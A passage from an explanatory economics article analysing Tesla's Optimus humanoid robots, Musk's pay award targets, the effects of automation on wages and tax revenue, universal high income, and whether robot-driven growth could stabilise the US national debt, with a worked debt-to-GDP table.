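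In July, Musk promised investors that the spending would bring "incredible returns", according to PBS News' *Earnings at Musk's Tesla fall as spending on research cuts into profit*. He has also forecast that Optimus will eventually supply about 80 per cent of Tesla's value. Tesla's shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October, which made the company worth about $1.5 trillion, and 80 per cent of that is $1.2 trillion. A mature company might be worth 20 times its annual profit, so Optimus would have to earn about $61 billion a year after tax to be worth that much. In the earlier example, Tesla could earn this by selling a million robots a year if it had no rivals, but it would need to sell more than four million a year if rivals could sell at $40,000.

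### Musk's pay award

Musk also has a personal stake in the number of robots. In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders approved an award to him of up to about 424 million shares over ten years, in 12 equal parts. To earn each part, he must meet one target for Tesla's market value and one for its operations. The market-value targets run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. If he met every target, the shares would be worth about $1 trillion before deductions.

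One of the operating targets is to deliver a million robots. The others are 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to the driving software, a million robotaxis in service, and eight levels of annual profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs, starting at $50 billion. The robot target is a total for the whole period, so the Fremont line could meet it in one year if it ran at its designed capacity.

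The robot target does not depend on the robots' price, their profit or how much useful work they do. If Tesla's market value were $2 trillion, one part of the award would be worth about $18 billion before deductions. Musk therefore has a financial incentive to deliver a million robots even if Tesla loses money on them, as long as investors still value the company highly enough. Like any chief executive with a large shareholding, he also has a financial incentive to persuade investors that the robots will be valuable.

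Musk has given a different reason for wanting the shares. He told investors in October 2025 that he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over Tesla. The award would bring him closer to the quarter of the votes he had asked for.

### Would Tesla need more workers?

Musk told Patel and Collison that Tesla would employ more people as Optimus spread through its factories. He could be right only if total output grows faster than output per worker. By the earlier formula, output would have to rise by more than 25 per cent if robots do 20 per cent of the work, and to more than ten times its current level if they do 90 per cent. Tesla delivered 2 per cent fewer cars in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, so new jobs would have to come mainly from making robots and other new products.

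Musk made a much bleaker prediction for workers in the same interview, saying that companies made up entirely of AI and robots would "vastly outperform any corporations that have people in the loop". He compared them to a spreadsheet on a laptop, which can replace a skyscraper full of people doing calculations by hand and would work less well if people calculated some of the cells. Tesla could hire more people for several years before this happened, but if Musk is right, keeping human workers would eventually make it uncompetitive.

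### What happens to wages

Economists have found mixed effects from ordinary factory robots. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American regions from 1990 to 2007 and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although less skilled workers' share of jobs fell.

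A million humanoids would be about six for every thousand American workers. If they had the same effect as the robots Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, they would reduce the share of people in work by a little over one percentage point and wages by about 2.5 per cent. The real effect might be larger, because a humanoid, unlike a welding arm, is meant to do many jobs.

As long as robots can do only part of a job, they can raise the pay of people who do the rest. If robots carry all the boxes in a warehouse, a technician who keeps ten of them running becomes more valuable. Once robots can do the whole job as well as a person, no employer has reason to pay a person much more than a robot costs. By the earlier calculation, an hour's work costs $4.30 with a $30,000 robot and about $2 with a $14,000 robot, both well below the federal minimum wage of $7.25.

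In Trammell and Korinek's simplest model, wages do not fall even then. They stay at the value of what a person can produce, while the robots' output grows and the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) finds that wages can fall. It treats jobs as bundles of tasks, some harder to automate than others. Automation pushes people out of tasks, while investment gives them more machines to work with and raises the value of the tasks they still do. Wages may rise indefinitely if there are always harder tasks left for people, but they collapse if machines can do everything. They can start to fall before that if automation outpaces investment, and shortages of land or minerals make the fall worse.

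Lower pay would not necessarily leave people poorer. If wages halved and prices fell by 70 per cent, a worker could buy about 67 per cent more than before. Robots could make food, clothes and furniture much cheaper, but they could do less to lower rent in a city where land is scarce, and rent is the largest expense for many low-paid workers.

### Universal high income

Musk's answer to the loss of wages is a "universal high income". The phrase plays on universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. He discussed the idea with the Indian investor and podcaster Nikhil Kamath in November 2025. In that conversation, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he also said he expected AI to make work optional in the coming decades.

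The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $60,000 a year would cost about $16 trillion, which is half of what the country now produces and about three times what the federal government collects in tax. If the economy grew fivefold, the same payment would take about a tenth of output, which is feasible. At 10 per cent growth a year, the economy would reach that size in 17 years.

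The richest tenth of American households own nearly 90 per cent of the shares held by households, so they would receive most of the profits from robots. To benefit much, everyone else would need cheaper goods, government payments or shares of their own. A government could tax the owners and pay out the proceeds, or build up a fund that owned part of the robot companies. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that it built with oil money. The problem is mostly political, because people whose work is no longer needed can't strike and would have to rely on their votes to get a share.

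### Can robots solve the national debt?

Musk told Patel that the country was "1000% going to go bankrupt" without AI and robots, and that nothing else would solve the national debt. He was explaining his time at the Department of Government Efficiency, where he led efforts to cut federal spending in 2025. He said he had hoped the cuts would delay bankruptcy until the robots arrived.

His figures for the present are about right. The debt was $38.5 trillion in February 2026, and interest on it cost about $1 trillion a year, more than the military budget, as Ma reported. The government owes some of that debt to its own agencies. In *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (February 2026), the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares official projections for Congress, expected the debt owed to other lenders to rise from 101 per cent of annual output (GDP) in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036.

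Three things determine what happens to that percentage. If b is the debt as a share of GDP, i the average interest rate on it, g the growth of GDP in dollars (including inflation) and p the primary deficit, meaning the government's borrowing before it pays interest, then

next year's b = b × (1 + i)/(1 + g) + p

Growth shrinks the debt relative to the economy, while interest and the primary deficit increase it. p is about 2.5 per cent of GDP and i about 3.5 per cent, based on the Budget Office's figures. The table shows what a starting debt of 101 per cent of GDP would become after ten years.

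| Case | Growth in dollars | Interest rate | Primary deficit | Debt after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 4% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 121% |
| Fast growth, same interest rate | 12% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 64% |
| Fast growth, higher rate | 12% | 8% | 2.5% | 92% |
| Fast growth, much higher rate | 12% | 11.5% | 2.5% | 121% |
| The same, with weaker tax revenue | 12% | 11.5% | 5.5% | 150% |
| Fast growth with falling prices | 1.2% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 154% |

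The first row is very close to the official projection. The second row shows what Musk has in mind, with double-digit growth that would cut the debt by more than a third relative to the economy, even if the government kept overspending. Much slower growth would be enough to stop the debt from rising relative to the economy. At today's interest rate, that would take growth of about 6 per cent in dollars, or 4 per cent after 2 per cent inflation.

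Interest rates would probably rise, however. If investors could earn 20 per cent from a robot factory, they would not lend to the government at 3.5 per cent. People who expected to be much richer in a few years would also have less reason to save. The government's interest costs would rise gradually, because it has fixed the rate on much of its debt for years, but it must refinance about a third of the debt every year. Sudden growth would therefore help the government more than growth that lenders expected.

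### A tax system built on wages

The fifth row of the table reflects another problem, which is that most federal revenue comes from taxes on work. Individual income taxes, paid mostly on wages, bring in about half of federal revenue. Payroll taxes, which fall only on earnings from work, bring in another third, and corporate income tax about a tenth. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxes labour at more than 25 per cent and equipment and software at about 5 per cent.

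If those were the only two tax rates and workers received 60 per cent of national income, the government would collect 17 per cent of GDP, close to what it actually collects. If robots reduced the workers' share to 45 per cent, the government would collect 14 per cent, and the primary deficit would rise from 2.5 to 5.5 per cent of GDP, as in that row.

Pensions already being paid rise with prices, so they would shrink relative to a fast-growing economy, and the savings could offset much of the lost tax revenue. But people who lost their jobs would need more support, and a universal high income would cost far more than these savings.

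The falling prices that Musk forecasts would make the debt harder to repay. He told Kamath that AI and robots would probably cause "significant deflation", because output would grow faster than the supply of money, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’* (2025). Deflation reduces the dollars that people and companies earn and pay in tax, but not the dollars that the government already owes. In the last row, output grows by 10 per cent a year and prices fall by 8, so the economy grows by about 1 per cent in dollars and the debt reaches 154 per cent of GDP. The Federal Reserve could prevent this by creating money faster, and would almost certainly try.

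Musk was wrong that nothing else could solve the debt problem. With ordinary growth and an interest rate of 3.5 per cent, Congress could hold the debt at 101 per cent of GDP by raising taxes or cutting spending by about 2 per cent of GDP, or roughly $600 billion a year. That would be painful, and Congress has shown little willingness to do it. The country is also unlikely to go bankrupt in the ordinary sense, because it borrows in dollars that it can create, though creating them on a large scale would cause inflation. Ma cites the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which campaigns for lower deficits and warns that some form of fiscal crisis is almost inevitable without a change of course.

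If robots did take over much of the work, Congress could protect its revenue by taxing profits more heavily, but competition between robot makers would limit how much this raised. In the earlier example, a Tesla without rivals would make $95,000 on each robot, and the 21 per cent corporate tax would raise about $20,000 of that. With rivals selling at $27,000, the tax would raise $420. Most of the gain would go to customers through lower prices, and the government would need to tax spending or land to collect a share of it.
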